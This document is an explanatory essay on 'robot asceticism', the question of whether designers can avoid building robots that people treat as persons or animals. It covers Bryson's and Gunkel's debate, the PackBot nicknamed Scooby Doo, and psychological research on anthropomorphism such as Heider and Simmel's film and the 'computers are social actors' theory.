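# Robot asceticism: can designers avoid building robots that people treat as persons or animals?

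## What robot asceticism means

Robot asceticism is the policy of not building robots that people feel moral concern for, and of not treating robots as companions. The name comes from the philosopher David Gunkel, who used "asceticism" in an objection to the computer scientist Joanna Bryson. Bryson argues that people should build robots as tools and think of them that way. Gunkel replies that people bond even with machines that nobody meant to be lovable. Asceticism usually means self-denial on principle, which suggests that the policy asks people to hold back from something that comes easily to them.

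An often-repeated example of such a bond is a bomb-disposal robot that American soldiers in Iraq called Scooby Doo. It was a PackBot, made by the US company iRobot. *iRobot's PackBot on the front lines* (United Press International, 2006) described the PackBot as a squat, rectangular machine of 44 pounds with treads on both sides, up to eight cameras and an optional arm with a claw. An operator drove it remotely. Soldiers scrawled the name on this one and added a tally of its successes, which Northshore Magazine gives as 17 improvised explosive devices, a car bomb and an unexploded bomb. Then an explosion destroyed it. A soldier took the remains to a repair depot, where a technician offered him a new robot. Gizmodo's *The Sad Story of a Real Life R2-D2* reports that the soldier refused it and wanted Scooby Doo back.

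Much of this story comes from iRobot, so it calls for some caution. The company's chief executive, Colin Angle, told it at a technology conference. In the Reuters report carried by the NZ Herald, he credits the robot with 35 successful missions, while the tally comes to 19. The two figures may count different things, since a mission need not end with a disarmed bomb. Angle also had a reason to like the story, because iRobot hoped to build a machine that would inspire similar feelings in civilians. But the core of the story is probably true, because Hills, in *Robots Are a Soldier's Best Friend*, quotes an account from the repair shop itself in which the soldier is also visibly upset and does not want a replacement.

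iRobot's designers had already done most of what an ascetic would ask to prevent this. The PackBot had no face or fur, and its units were interchangeable. The operator controlled it, so he was well placed to know that it had no purposes apart from his own. The soldiers added the name and the tally. But the robot still moved around and took the blast in a person's place, and no designer could change that, because that was its job.

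Bomb-disposal robots may still have had some personality to remove. Carpenter interviewed 23 bomb-disposal personnel for her thesis, *The Quiet Professional*. Evan Ackerman, reporting on it in IEEE Spectrum's *Soldiers can get emotionally attached to robots*, took its advice to be that the next generation of these robots should have less personality. He doubted this would work, because people can find a personality in just about any object. In Popular Science's *Robots Go to War*, Mark Del Giorno, an engineer whose company built a four-wheeled robot for the US Army, traced the personality to things like slightly loose steering, which nobody chose as a social cue. A designer who knows about the steering can tighten it, but it is hard to see how anyone could list all such quirks before the robot reaches its users.

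### Tool robots, social robots and moral patients

In *Social Robots and Society*, Nyholm and colleagues (2023) give the usual working definition of a robot as an embodied machine that takes in information through sensors and acts on its surroundings through actuators, such as motors and grippers, to do certain tasks. A social robot is designed to interact with people through social cues such as speech, gaze or gesture. One example is Paro, a robotic baby seal that responds to touch. A tool robot is built to do a job and has no feature intended to evoke emotion. Examples are the PackBot and the Roomba, which Nyholm and colleagues compare to a hockey puck or a beetle.

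Whether a robot is a tool robot or a social robot depends on what its designer intended, not on how people react to it. If reactions counted, the PackBot would become a social robot as soon as a soldier named it, and by definition no tool robot could draw affection. Some robots are harder to classify. A cleaning robot that plays a cheerful tune when it finishes the floor is mostly a tool robot, but the tune seems meant to win affection.

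Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human, as when a child calls her teddy bear sad. Prescott and Robillard (2020), in *Are friends electric?*, point to evidence that people credit robots with intentions more readily than with experience. For example, an owner can say that a robot vacuum cleaner "wants" to get under the sofa without supposing that it minds being stuck there.

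A moral patient is a being that can be wronged, so that others owe it something for its own sake. Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, illustrate "for its own sake" with a wheelchair. A wheelchair can matter a great deal morally because its user's life depends on it, but it matters only for the user's sake, so someone who smashes it wrongs the user. By the same reasoning, a saboteur who wrecked a PackBot just before a mission would wrong the soldiers who then had to walk up to the bomb.

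Philosophers disagree about what would make a machine a moral patient. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) focus on consciousness and robust agency, which is roughly the capacity to set and pursue goals based on one's own beliefs and desires. They treat agency without consciousness as the more controversial basis, since many philosophers think a moral patient must be conscious. They think a system that had both, and could be happy or suffer, would very plausibly merit moral consideration.

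### Restraint in capacities and restraint in appearance

Bryson recommends two kinds of restraint, often together. Restraint in capacities means not giving robots whatever would make them moral patients, above all the ability to suffer. *Clones should not be slaves* (Bryson 2015) argues that people own what they manufacture and nobody should own a moral subject (here meaning a moral patient), so nobody should manufacture one. *Robots Should Be Slaves* (Bryson 2010) adds that a robot could detect that someone is damaging it, report this and even avoid the person, all without feeling distress.

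Restraint in appearance means not building robots that look or behave in ways that make people feel the robots are moral patients, whatever goes on inside them. In a 2010 chapter, Bryson asks builders to avoid humanlike bodies where they can, and to let owners see a robot's program as well as its outward social behaviour so that they think of it as less human.

A robot can satisfy robot asceticism in its capacities but not in its appearance. Paro, for example, has big eyes and a soft coat, but no one has reason to think it can suffer. In principle, a plain grey cabinet could also house a mind that can suffer. That would be the worse failure, because people would hurt it without feeling any guilt. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) repeats the advice of the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza that designers should avoid systems of unclear moral standing altogether,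 partly because the uncertainty could mislead users. To follow that advice, designers would have to consider capacities and appearance together.

Restraint in capacities is difficult because philosophers disagree about which capacities make something a moral patient. Bryson (2016), in *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, holds that engineers can stay agnostic about whether machines have felt experience, because they can avoid building motivation systems that include suffering. This works if suffering is what matters, but if robust agency is enough by itself, as some philosophers think, an engineer could leave out suffering and still build a moral patient.

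The disagreement between Bryson and Gunkel over asceticism is mainly about how robots appear to people, though, and the PackBot story shows why. There is no sign that anyone in it thought the robot could suffer. Its makers had given it none of the capacities that would justify treating it as a person or an animal, yet a soldier still grieved over it. Engineers decide what a robot can do, but how people see it depends partly on the people themselves.

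### Thanking, attachment, concern and belief

Discussions of people "treating robots as alive" usually conflate four responses: an automatic social reaction, attachment, moral concern, and the belief that the robot is a moral patient. These responses commit a person to different things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

An automatic social reaction is a polite response that people give before thinking about whom it is for. In a poll of 1,500 British adults for the greeting-card company Moonpig, 27% said they thank their in-car navigation, 26% voice assistants, and 23% AI tools such as ChatGPT, according to IT Brief UK's *Britons now thank AI & satnavs more than colleagues* (2026). Moonpig has an interest in headlines about gratitude, but other surveys have also found that people are polite to devices. In Pew Research Center's *5 things to know about Americans and their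 smart speakers* (2019), 54% of American smart-speaker owners said "please" to the device at least occasionally. KTVZ's *Americans, Danes and Swedes are the least polite to AI, survey finds* reports a YouGov survey of more than 12,000 AI users in 17 countries, in which 43% regularly used "please" or "thank you". These surveys measure polite words and give little evidence of the reasons for them. Still, many of Moonpig's respondents called their everyday thanks automatic, and a driver can thank the satnav at the end of a trip while switching it off. A driver who felt moral concern for the device, or believed it was a moral patient, would at least hesitate to do that.

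Attachment is a lasting emotional bond with a particular object. Prescott and Robillard mention cars and wedding rings among the things people have valued relationships with. Someone who loses a wedding ring may grieve for years and take no comfort in an identical replacement, but nobody thinks the ring was wronged. People can therefore be intensely attached to an object without any moral concern for it. The refusal of a replacement in the Scooby Doo story is a sign of attachment, but it doesn't prove moral concern.

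Moral concern is a person's feeling or judgement, correct or not, that something should be spared harm for its own sake. Hills mentions an Army colonel who stopped a test of a centipede-like mine-clearing robot because he considered the test "inhumane". His choice of word suggests that he was concerned for the robot rather than the budget. Moral concern need not rest on a belief about the robot, since someone can wince when a robot is hit while being sure that it feels nothing.

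Believing that a robot is a moral patient differs from merely treating it as one, because a belief can be false. The clearest recent example involves a chatbot. Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, told the press that the company's language model LaMDA had become a sentient person and deserved rights, a case Nyholm and colleagues discuss. Unlike people who treat a satnav as a person, Lemoine argued for his view and expected others to act on it.

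The bomb-disposal teams were plainly attached to their robots, but they seem not to have believed that the robots were persons or animals. IEEE Spectrum quotes Carpenter as saying that the interviewees "were very clear it was a tool". It is less clear whether they felt moral concern for the robots. In University of Washington's *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield*, Carpenter says that some of them called a wrecked robot a "poor little guy", which sounds like sympathy for the robot but could as easily be rough affection. Scooby Doo's team often drove it up to bombs, but this doesn't show that they felt little concern for it, since armies send people into danger too and nobody infers that soldiers have no concern for one another.

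These distinctions matter because stronger commitments have greater consequences. Saying "thank you" takes a second. Attachment can lead an owner to spend time and money on a robot. Moral concern could make an operator hesitate to send the robot into danger, and if the belief that robots are moral patients spread, it would put pressure on the law. A survey of people who say "please" to a smart speaker therefore doesn't undermine Bryson's position.

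### What would count as success

Whether designers can achieve robot asceticism depends on how much one asks of it, and there are at least three standards in play.

The strictest standard for robot asceticism is that nobody feels anything for the robot. By this standard, a single grieving soldier shows that a design has failed. The PackBot failed even though it does about as little to encourage attachment as a mobile robot can. Ackerman's doubt about robots with less personality is strongest against this standard. Bryson asks for less, and readily accepts in the 2010 chapter that some people will talk to their robots, as others talk to plants and doorknobs.

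A more modest standard is that fewer people respond to the robot as a person or animal, or that they respond less strongly. The Scooby Doo story can't show whether a design meets this standard, because that requires a comparison with how many operators would have bonded, and how strongly, with a PackBot that had a dog's head and whimpered when it fell over. The comparison matters in practice because a plainer robot may be less agile. When the University of Washington publicized Carpenter's study, the armed forces were already moving towards robots that look more like people and animals, because such bodies climb stairs and get through narrow spaces better. Plainness may be worth some loss of agility if it halves the response, but probably not if it reduces it by only a twentieth.

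The most permissive standard, and the closest to Bryson's own words, allows people to respond to robots as if they were persons or animals, provided they still make good decisions. On the 2010 account, the task is to make sure that most people understand that robots are machines and spend time and money on them in proportion to their usefulness, "not to stop people from naming or petting their robots". The 2016 paper compares this to the way people treat fictional characters and plush toys, which can move them even though they know that nobody is there. Bryson also supplies a test case, a burning building in which no one should hesitate to save a human rather than a robot. For a bomb-disposal team, the equivalent test is whether the operator sends the most suitable robot even when it is the favourite. Soldiers told Carpenter that their attachments did not affect their performance, which is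 reassuring, but soldiers would be likely to say this even if it were not true.

Gunkel replies that people bond with bomb-disposal robots, but the strength of this objection depends on the standard. It defeats a policy that requires people to have no response at all. If the aim is only to reduce the response, the objection shows just that the response will not reach zero. Bryson's permissive version requires only that people decide well, so the objection would also have to show that the bonds lead people to choose badly, and a soldier's grief in a repair shop does not show that. The permissive version has its own problem, though. It makes a cuddly robot acceptable if its owners decide well and a plain one a failure if its owners do not. It is then hard to say why designers should limit themselves to plain robots at all, unless plainness turns out to help people decide well.

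## The argument for restraint and the objection that people cannot keep to it

Bryson thinks plainness helps people decide well, because owners reason better about a machine when they do not picture it as human. She made the case in *Robots Should Be Slaves*, a chapter that grew out of a 2007 meeting in Oxford on artificial companions. Other contributors to the book wanted such companions to act as friends or peers, but Bryson wanted people to build, sell and legally treat them as owned servants. She defines robots more broadly than usual, to include any artificial thing that turns perception into action in the real world, even a digital assistant that only listens and talks.

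### Why owners should owe their robots nothing

The argument starts from ownership. People design, make, own and operate robots, and Bryson writes that people also decide robots' goals, whether directly or by choosing how a robot will learn. She infers that calling a robot a peer misdescribes the relationship, since one party owns the other. The legal philosopher John Danaher, on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, finds ownership a weak foundation because property is a human institution and not a feature of nature. That is true, but Bryson's argument needs only the prediction that companies will expect to own and sell robots as long as they pay to build them.

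She also thinks servants are good to have, provided nobody dehumanises a person to get them. About 30% of households in a set of British villages had servants between 1574 and 1821, when cooking and cleaning could keep two people busy for twelve hours a day. But human servants have goals of their own and deserve the chance to pursue them. A robot could do the work without this problem, as long as its builders give it no goals that its service would frustrate.

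Treating robots as peers takes time, money and responsibility. People can keep up only so many relationships, and Bryson worries that they will choose robots because robots are easier company. Owners can delete something stupid they did from a robot's memory, or switch the robot off without asking when they want an early night. As examples of the harm, she says that electronic pets called Tamagotchis have distracted drivers into fatal accidents, and she suspects that radio, television and computer games contributed to the long decline of community life in America. Neither example shows robots taking the place of friends. She also allows that some people could benefit, since isolated older people are healthier with a dog and might get something similar from a machine. The argument from wasted time therefore cannot support a general ban on companion robots, because it depends on what a particular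 owner would otherwise be doing.

The argument from responsibility is stronger, at least for weapons. If an army lets people say that a robot decided to shoot, the commanders who sent it can escape blame. Bryson compares this to blaming the privates for the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, when the chain of command had created the conditions they worked in. Her civilian example is an unstaffed railway station, where nobody is there to apologise or find a taxi to the airport when a train misses its stop. But the railway company shed that responsibility by removing its staff. People don't mistake ticket machines for persons, so making the machines plainer would not have restored it.

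Bryson concludes from these problems that builders must make robots to which owners owe nothing beyond the decency that people show to any object. People disapprove of someone who takes a sledgehammer to a rare car, but they do not think he has wronged the car. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gives the opposite advice. He argues that it is safer, when in doubt, to treat something as an agent, because trivialising a sentient being would be such a bad mistake. Bryson replies that this generosity also has drawbacks, and that Dennett leaves them out.

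Bryson defends the same duty on different grounds in *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, published in 2016 and again in a journal version in 2018. She grants that a society could choose to make robots moral patients, since people already treat certain books and flags that way, but she asks whether it should. She assumes that a good moral system is coherent and disturbs existing norms as little as possible. People can change only the norms in the case of animals, but they can also change the robots themselves, which Bryson thinks is usually less disruptive. She therefore concludes that we are "obliged not to build AI we are obliged to".

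Bryson argues that engineers can leave out suffering, and so stay agnostic about machine experience. Her evidence is that many AI systems already act on their own initiative and none of them suffers, but someone agnostic about machine experience cannot be sure that none suffers. She must at least assume that suffering requires a certain kind of motivation, such as fear of injury or longing for status, and that engineers can tell whether a machine has it. That seems reasonable for a robot whose goals somebody wrote by hand, but less so for one that acquired them in training. Bryson says that training does not excuse designers, because they understand the basic principles of optimisation. That is plausible as a claim about blame, but an engineer can be to blame for a machine without knowing what is going on inside it.

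Some researchers suspect that a highly capable machine would need pain and social striving, as animals seem to. Bryson sees no evidence for this so far. If it were true, she would want people to work out laws and norms before going any further.

### Backups, spare bodies and the robot that was there

Under Bryson's design rules, builders should avoid the human form and open the robot's program to its owner. They should also have the robot continuously back up its brain to another site over a wireless network. They should mass-produce its body and make it easy to swap, so that after a fire the owner can load the old memories into a new body, which may need some retraining. If builders do all this, owners should pass her test of the burning building without hesitation.

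The rules are less strict than the word "asceticism" suggests. Bryson imagines a household assistant that appears on the nearest screen and has a different personality for each family member. She apparently accepts machines with some personality, provided that losing the machine would not matter much.

But spare bodies help only if people will accept the copy. In *HRI ethics and type-token ambiguity*, Arnold and Scheutz examine this using the distinction between types and tokens from the philosophy of language. A model of robot vacuum cleaner is a type, and each machine of that model is a token. Bryson's rule works best if owners care only about the type. However, a particular robot soon acquires a history. It gets dented, its owner decorates it, and it may learn how someone likes to be helped out of the bath. Arnold and Scheutz mention Roomba owners and soldiers with PackBots who wanted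 their own damaged machine back instead of an identical one that worked.

A backup can preserve some of this history, such as what the robot learned about the bath, because that information can move to a new body. A technician could also copy the dent exactly, but the new body would still not be the one that was there when it happened. A PackBot is an extreme case because an operator drove it, so its memory presumably held little to restore. A backup would probably not have contained whatever the soldier with Scooby Doo wanted back.

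The backup rule could even strengthen people's attachment to robots that remember things. A household robot whose memories passed from body to body for twenty years would hold more information about its owner than any single machine could gather. Arnold and Scheutz recommend passing important memories on to a successor so that, for example, a person with dementia keeps the benefit when the machine is replaced. They accept that physical contact with a robot will create some attachment whatever designers do.

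The rule may well work in the fire test, though. Arnold and Scheutz observe that countless computers and smartphones lie unmourned in landfills. Many people are devoted to their phones but throw the old one in a drawer once their photographs and messages are on a new one. Likewise, an owner who believed her robot's memories were safe on a server would have less reason to run back into a burning house for it, however fond of it she was. So a backup could make people more attached to a robot but less likely to take risks for it.

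Two complications remain. The first is that a rescue robot may be the only one of its kind for miles. Arnold and Scheutz point out that if such a robot is lost, the people it would have reached next could die. A rescuer who hesitated to sacrifice it might be thinking only of other humans. For the rule to hold here, there must be a spare robot nearby as well as a backup on a server. The second is privacy. Arnold and Scheutz describe a care home resident who relies on a robot to recount fading private memories and not to share them. Continuously copying the robot's data to another site creates another place from which those memories could leak.

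### The charge of asceticism

Gunkel made his objection in *The Other Question: Can and Should Robots Have Rights?*, an article that appeared online in 2017 and in print in 2018. He sorts views by whether they hold that robots can have rights and whether they hold that robots should. Bryson goes among those who say that robots can but should not, and Gunkel (2019) put her there again in a set of lecture slides. His argument against her runs roughly as follows:

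1. The policy forbids designers to build robots as companions, and it forbids users to treat robots as companions.
2. People respond socially and emotionally to robots anyway, even to robots that nobody designed for it.
3. It is therefore doubtful whether the policy is valid, or whether anyone could carry it out.

He cites the bomb-disposal teams and experiments on empathy for robots as evidence. Danaher, who has doubts about much else in the article, likes this objection and thinks the policy could be extremely difficult to put into practice.

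Gunkel's description of the policy fits designers better than users. Bryson addresses her rules to the people who build, sell and regulate robots, and says builders must ensure that owners have no obligations to their robots. She does tell users that it would be a great loss to waste their lives "socialising" with artefacts, but she leaves them free to be fond of a robot, as long as most of them understand that it is a machine.

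Carpenter's bomb-disposal teams meet that condition, so their attachment does not count against Bryson. A study would count against her if it found that large numbers of people believe a plain robot is a person or an animal, or that people who know it is a machine still let a human fare worse for its sake.

The most awkward evidence for Bryson comes from her own chapter. In the mid-1990s she worked on a humanoid robot that did not work at all. Many well-educated colleagues told her, unprompted and as soon as they saw or heard of the robot, that unplugging it would be unethical. Some had never seen it, so their moral judgement had little to do with affection. Bryson blames a general confusion about what makes humans special, which leads people to extend moral concern to anything that seems to speak, remember or be conscious. If that is the cause, the accurate public information she recommends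 may not be enough to correct it, because her colleagues can hardly have lacked information. However, the robot's humanoid design broke her own rule about the human form, so the story is also a reason to keep the rule.

Gunkel's conclusion also depends on the principle that people should not adopt a rule they cannot follow. Bryson accepts this principle. She writes in the 2016 paper that "ought" requires "able", and she bases her demand for coherence on the view that unenforceable laws are not useful. If her policy told users to feel nothing, it would fail by her own standards. But people often break rules that they are able to follow, and those rules can still have an effect. Speed limits, for example, slow traffic even though drivers often exceed them.

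### If only the rule for users fails

Even if Gunkel is right that no amount of information will stop users from bonding with robots, design may still affect how much concern a robot draws. Designers might as well build whatever sells only if a robot with a face draws no more concern than a robot without one, and stories about plain robots alone cannot establish that.

If design does make a difference, designers have more to do when the rule for users fails. When parents cannot watch their children every second, the sensible response is to put a fence around the pond. Bryson reasons in a similar way. She distrusts people's intuitions about robots because people so easily extend the same intuitions to plush toys, and she expects anyone with something to sell to exploit those intuitions.

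Designers are also in a better position to keep their rule, because they choose whether to give a robot features such as eyelashes, whereas people don't choose to become fond of it. A company may not want to leave out such features if its rivals include them. That is a serious commercial problem, but it is unrelated to whether people can control their feelings.

Gunkel's objection does mean that plain design won't be enough by itself. Designers who leave off the face still have to plan for owners who get attached anyway. Arnold and Scheutz suggest some modest measures that don't require anyone to stop having feelings. A robot should perhaps avoid the first person when it describes damage, so that it reports a fault in the left wheel instead of saying that it is hurt. They also suggest warning people that losing the robot may upset them much more than they imagine.

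### Whether a bond can create an obligation

Gunkel doubts that the policy is feasible and also that it is valid. The second doubt makes more sense in light of his general view of moral status. In *Robot Rights* (2018), he examined the existing positions and found that none of them held up, according to the publisher's summary (Penguin's *Robot Rights*, 2024). In the last chapter, he turns to a relational approach, according to Leonardo's *Review of Robot Rights*.

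According to Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing* (2025), philosophers usually decide which property, such as sentience, is sufficient for moral status, then check whether the thing in front of them has it. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh think that people actually first respond to something as mattering or not mattering, within some relationship, and afterwards find a property that justifies the response. They also think that moral status itself comes from the relationship.

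If the relational view is right, Bryson's proposal has a more serious problem than feasibility. She wants builders to guarantee that owners owe a robot nothing by leaving out the capacity to suffer. But on the relational view, an obligation could arise from the relationship between the soldier and his PackBot, which no engineer can leave out. The bonds that Gunkel cites would then be a possible source of duties to robots, whereas Bryson sees them only as a mistake or a harmless habit.

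In reply to the charge of relativism, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh say that moral status is a social fact with a certain stability and does not depend on what individuals happen to believe or want. So even on their account, a soldier who grieves for a robot does not make it a moral patient if the army treats it as equipment.

Henrik Skaug Sætra objects that people relate to things as they do because of the things' properties, so the relational approach amounts to the property-based approach it was meant to replace. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that they never meant to do without properties, and that they count properties as they appear to people within a relationship. But designers partly determine how a robot appears to people. On this view, a builder who gives a robot a pitiful whimper might be helping to create a real obligation, whereas on Bryson's view he would only be giving a false impression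 of one. The relational view therefore gives designers at least as good a reason as Bryson's to leave out the whimper.

Bryson and Gunkel agree on more than their reputation as opponents suggests. Bryson grants that a society could define robots as moral patients, although Gunkel, in 2020, mentions her alongside the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who called robot rights "a bit of a fairy tale". She also agrees with Gunkel that people construct moral status, but she thinks they can consider the drawbacks of constructing it for robots and decide not to. Gunkel follows the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, for whom people are obligated to respond to others before they know what those others are. If so, the obligation arises before people can make the choice Bryson describes.

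Danaher suspects that "obligated to respond" is ambiguous. It could mean only that someone who meets a strange new thing has to react to it before she has worked out what it is. This is true, but it is equally true of a falling rock and has no moral weight. It could also mean that she already owes the thing something. Gunkel would then have to explain why she owes something to a PackBot and not to the rock, and it is hard to see how he could do that without mentioning some difference between the two.

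### Servants and their owners

Gunkel also objects that if everyone followed Bryson, society would contain a large class of machines that exist to obey. He worries that commanding them could corrupt their owners, whether or not the machines feel anything. In his book *Person, Thing, Robot* (2023), he calls such proposals "Slavery 2.0".

Bryson's title invited this. She used "slave" to mean a servant you own, and assumed readers would take the word to imply that robots are not human. But the slaves of history were human, so the word suggests the opposite. She later stopped using the line in talks after realising that nobody can use the word without invoking that history. Her 2010 chapter already contained a better comparison for readers who dislike the idea of having servants. If a robot has no goals except those it takes from its owner, the owner can think of it as an extension of their own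 mind, like a diary that can also carry out tasks such as shopping.

Whatever the practice is called, Danaher thinks that whether it would do harm depends largely on what the robots look like. A class of servants resembling C-3PO, the humanoid robot in *Star Wars*, might be worrying, but robots do not have to look like that. Setting a dishwasher to start at midnight does not teach a person to be a tyrant. The worry about corruption therefore depends on the charge of asceticism. It applies to plain robots only if owners experience even those robots as somebody, as Gunkel says they do. If he is right, Bryson's policy would leave people giving orders all day to things that feel to them like persons.

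Bryson says the best argument she knows against her position is that maltreating something that reminds us of a human might lead us to treat humans or animals worse. Her answer, taken from the British principles of robotics she helped write, is to make the machine's lack of humanity transparent. Its appearance should not fool people into thinking it deserves empathy, and owners and other concerned people should be able to get a clear description of its goals and how its intelligence works.

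The description is less useful than the appearance for preventing bad habits. Bryson says that the information should be available for informed, long-term decisions and need not be constantly apparent. It could help someone decide whether to buy a robot, or how much of her life to arrange around it. But bad habits, if robots cause them, would form in daily use, such as when an owner shouts at the robot, and nobody reads the documentation then. So to prevent them, Bryson has to rely mainly on robots that do not seem like people.

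Robot companions have the same problem, probably in a worse form. An owner can wipe a robot friend's memory or turn it off in the middle of a conversation. Bryson suspects that people like robot companions partly because they want a peer who never argues and whom they can boss around like a pet dog, though she thinks this is probably mostly harmless. If it is bad for people to own and command something that seems like a person, a charming face makes the problem worse, because it makes the robot seem more like a person without changing the fact that it is owned.

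## Psychological theories of why machines seem alive

Removing a robot's charming face helps only if the face does much to make the robot seem alive. Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people can see life in things without faces. The classic demonstration is *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (Heider and Simmel, 1944). Other researchers had shown people faces out of context, so Heider and Simmel filmed a situation in which nothing had a face.

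### Triangles with motives

Heider and Simmel's film lasts about two and a half minutes. A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. Heider and Simmel cut the shapes out of cardboard and shifted them slightly between exposures. The large triangle hits the small one until the small one stops moving, then follows the disc into the rectangle and corners it. The small triangle and the disc get away, and the large triangle breaks the walls. Heider and Simmel themselves used words like "fight" when describing the film, because they thought a purely geometrical description would be too hard to follow.

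They showed the film to 34 undergraduates and asked them only to write down what happened. Thirty-three described living beings, usually people but in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story. In a typical story, a man has arranged to meet a girl, she turns up with another man, and the two men fight. The remaining student wrote about rectangles and corners until near the end, then called the large triangle "he".

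A second group of 36 was told to treat the shapes as persons, and 35 of them called the large triangle aggressive or something similar. A third group of 44 watched the film backwards. All but two still saw human actions, but they no longer agreed on the plot, and one student described an allegory about Man, Woman and Evil. So people saw characters whichever way the film ran, but the order of the movements strongly influenced who they took those characters to be.

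Heider and Simmel also tried to work out which features of the film produced these descriptions. When one shape rushed up to another and stopped, and the other moved off in the same direction at that instant, viewers saw the first shape hit the second. When a triangle and the door moved together, everyone saw the triangle move the door, although the joint movement could also have been the door moving the triangle. Heider and Simmel's explanation is that the triangle moved by itself in other scenes and the door never did. Viewers therefore took the triangle for something that can start a movement, which is roughly what the paper means here by a "person". Heider and Simmel expected the impression to reverse if the door moved by itself and the triangle never did.

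Almost any mobile robot moves by itself in this sense, and a designer can't change that while keeping the robot mobile. Designers can still show some restraint in how it moves. Heider and Simmel choreographed a fight and a chase in their film, and viewers saw both. A warehouse robot that follows a painted line at constant speed gives an onlooker much less to interpret. According to *Perception in dynamic scenes* (2019), viewers of the original film "almost inevitably" see rational agents, and later research has identified basic visual properties that make shapes seem animate. Engineers could presumably keep some of those properties out of a robot's movements when the job allows it.

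The experiment measured how people describe what they see. Nobody asked the students whether the small triangle deserved protection, and probably few would have said yes.

If self-propelled motion explains most of why machines seem alive, people should see less life in a machine they are steering than in one that seems to move by itself. A PackBot's operator knows exactly where its movements come from, so she should be less inclined to see it as somebody than a soldier watching from behind a wall. The team that named its robot Scooby Doo is some evidence against this explanation, but not a clear counterexample, since people also name things they are merely attached to.

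### The media equation

In their 1996 book *The Media Equation*, Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass made the much broader claim that people apply social rules to computers without thinking about it. Researchers usually call this the CASA theory, for "computers are social actors". Heyselaar (2023) explains the reasoning behind it in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*. Until very recently, only living things, and mostly humans, showed rich social behaviour, so people evolved quick, automatic responses to social cues. They have not had time to evolve an exception for machines, so a computer that praises someone's work triggers the same response as praise from a person.

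Reeves and Nass did not count this as anthropomorphism, which they understood as a conscious belief that takes effort to maintain. They thought people automatically accept what seems real and have to work to disbelieve it. Nass and others collected many examples. *Talking body* recounts that people preferred computers that flattered them and applied ideas about gender to the machines. *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions* adds that people cooperated more with a computer when it belonged to their colour-coded team.

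If Reeves and Nass are right, informing the public would do little to stop people's automatic reactions to machines, but designers could still leave out the social cues that trigger them. Leaving out cues would achieve less if very few are enough to trigger a reaction, as the theory's best-known experiment suggested.

People tend to be kinder about an interviewer when he asks about himself than when somebody else asks about him. In 1994, Nass and colleagues tested whether people treat computers the same way, using Stanford undergraduates who used computers every day. A computer taught each student 20 facts about American culture and then gave a 12-question test. It told every student that they had got 8 answers right, and it praised its own teaching. Ten students then rated its performance on the same computer, and ten others rated it on an identical computer in the next room. The average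 on an index of positive ratings was 5.6 for students who used the same computer and 4.5 for those who used the other one. Ratings on the same computer also varied less, which the researchers took as a sign of white lies.

The computer was already rather ascetic. It had no face or voice, never mentioned feelings, and called itself "this computer" rather than "I". Arnold and Scheutz suggest that robots avoid the first person when they report damage, but avoiding it here evidently did not stop people from being polite to the computer. However, the computer also praised itself, which is a fairly social thing for a computer to do.

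Heyselaar repeated the experiment with 132 participants at Radboud University in the Netherlands, following the original scripts, and found no effect. The average rating was 5.7 on both machines, and the spread of ratings was similar.

Heyselaar proposes that people respond socially to new technology and stop once it becomes ordinary. In the early 1990s, even daily users mostly used computers to write documents and emails, so a computer that commented on their answers was a novelty. Some longer studies fit this explanation. In one, children at first learned more from a robot tutor than from ordinary teaching, but the advantage shrank after three weeks. In another, people who chatted repeatedly with a chatbot over three weeks found it less likeable each time, though chatbots have become much more pleasant to talk to since Heyselaar cited that study.

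Another possibility is that the 1994 result was a fluke, since each group had only ten people and the difference was enormous by the standards of psychology. But *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* found that older adults, particularly those aged 43 to 51, still show the effect while those aged 18 to 29 do not. That pattern would be odd if the effect had never existed, and the older group is roughly the generation of the Stanford students. The study suggests familiarity as the cause, which might mean growing up with machines that talk back. It can hardly mean total time spent with computers, since the older adults have presumably had more.

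Heyselaar also suggests that the participants may have been polite to both machines, because people now assume that computers share data through the cloud. Both new averages are close to the polite one from 1994, which fits this explanation, but comparing ratings from students on two continents nearly thirty years apart is risky.

The novelty explanation needs sharper predictions before anyone relies on it. Heyselaar uses it to sort earlier findings. A talking car navigation system in 2005 and a lost robot in 2016 counted as new, and people treated them socially. A text chatbot in 2003 and robots in 2021 counted as familiar, and people did not treat them socially. It is hard to see why robots stopped being new between 2016 and 2021. If researchers decide which machines were new after seeing the results, no result can count against the explanation. A fair test would measure how familiar people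 are with a robot at the start and then follow them for months.

The original theory is easier to test, because Reeves and Nass wrote that *all* people respond this way, whatever their knowledge or experience. Heyselaar's result counts against that, as does *One size fits all*, in which participants were less considerate towards robots than towards humans, even after the researchers had adapted the task to suit robots. A weaker claim, that many people apply some social rules to some machines, is consistent with both results and with the owners who say "please" to their smart speakers.

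If habit does weaken the response, Bryson gets some of what she wants without help from designers. But people may also form new habits. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a proposal that experienced users develop social scripts for machines, which replace the ones they use with humans. Someone with such a script might talk to her robot every day in a way she would never talk to a friend or a tool, and it is not obvious that robot asceticism would have succeeded with her.

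### Three reasons to see a mind

The same machine can seem alive to one person and not to another, or only when it breaks. Self-propelled motion and social cues do not explain this variation, which Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo tried to explain in *On seeing human* (2007). They think people anthropomorphize a thing more when knowledge about humans comes to mind easily and seems to fit, when they want to understand and predict the thing, and when they want company.

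Knowledge about humans matters because people reason about unfamiliar things from what they know best. Children anthropomorphise animals freely, but do it less as they learn more about animals. Features that remind people of humans make them anthropomorphise more. Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* gives eyes and a voice as examples. Designers have more control over this factor than over the other two. This part of the theory would be wrong if humanlike features made no difference in experiments on robots' appearance.

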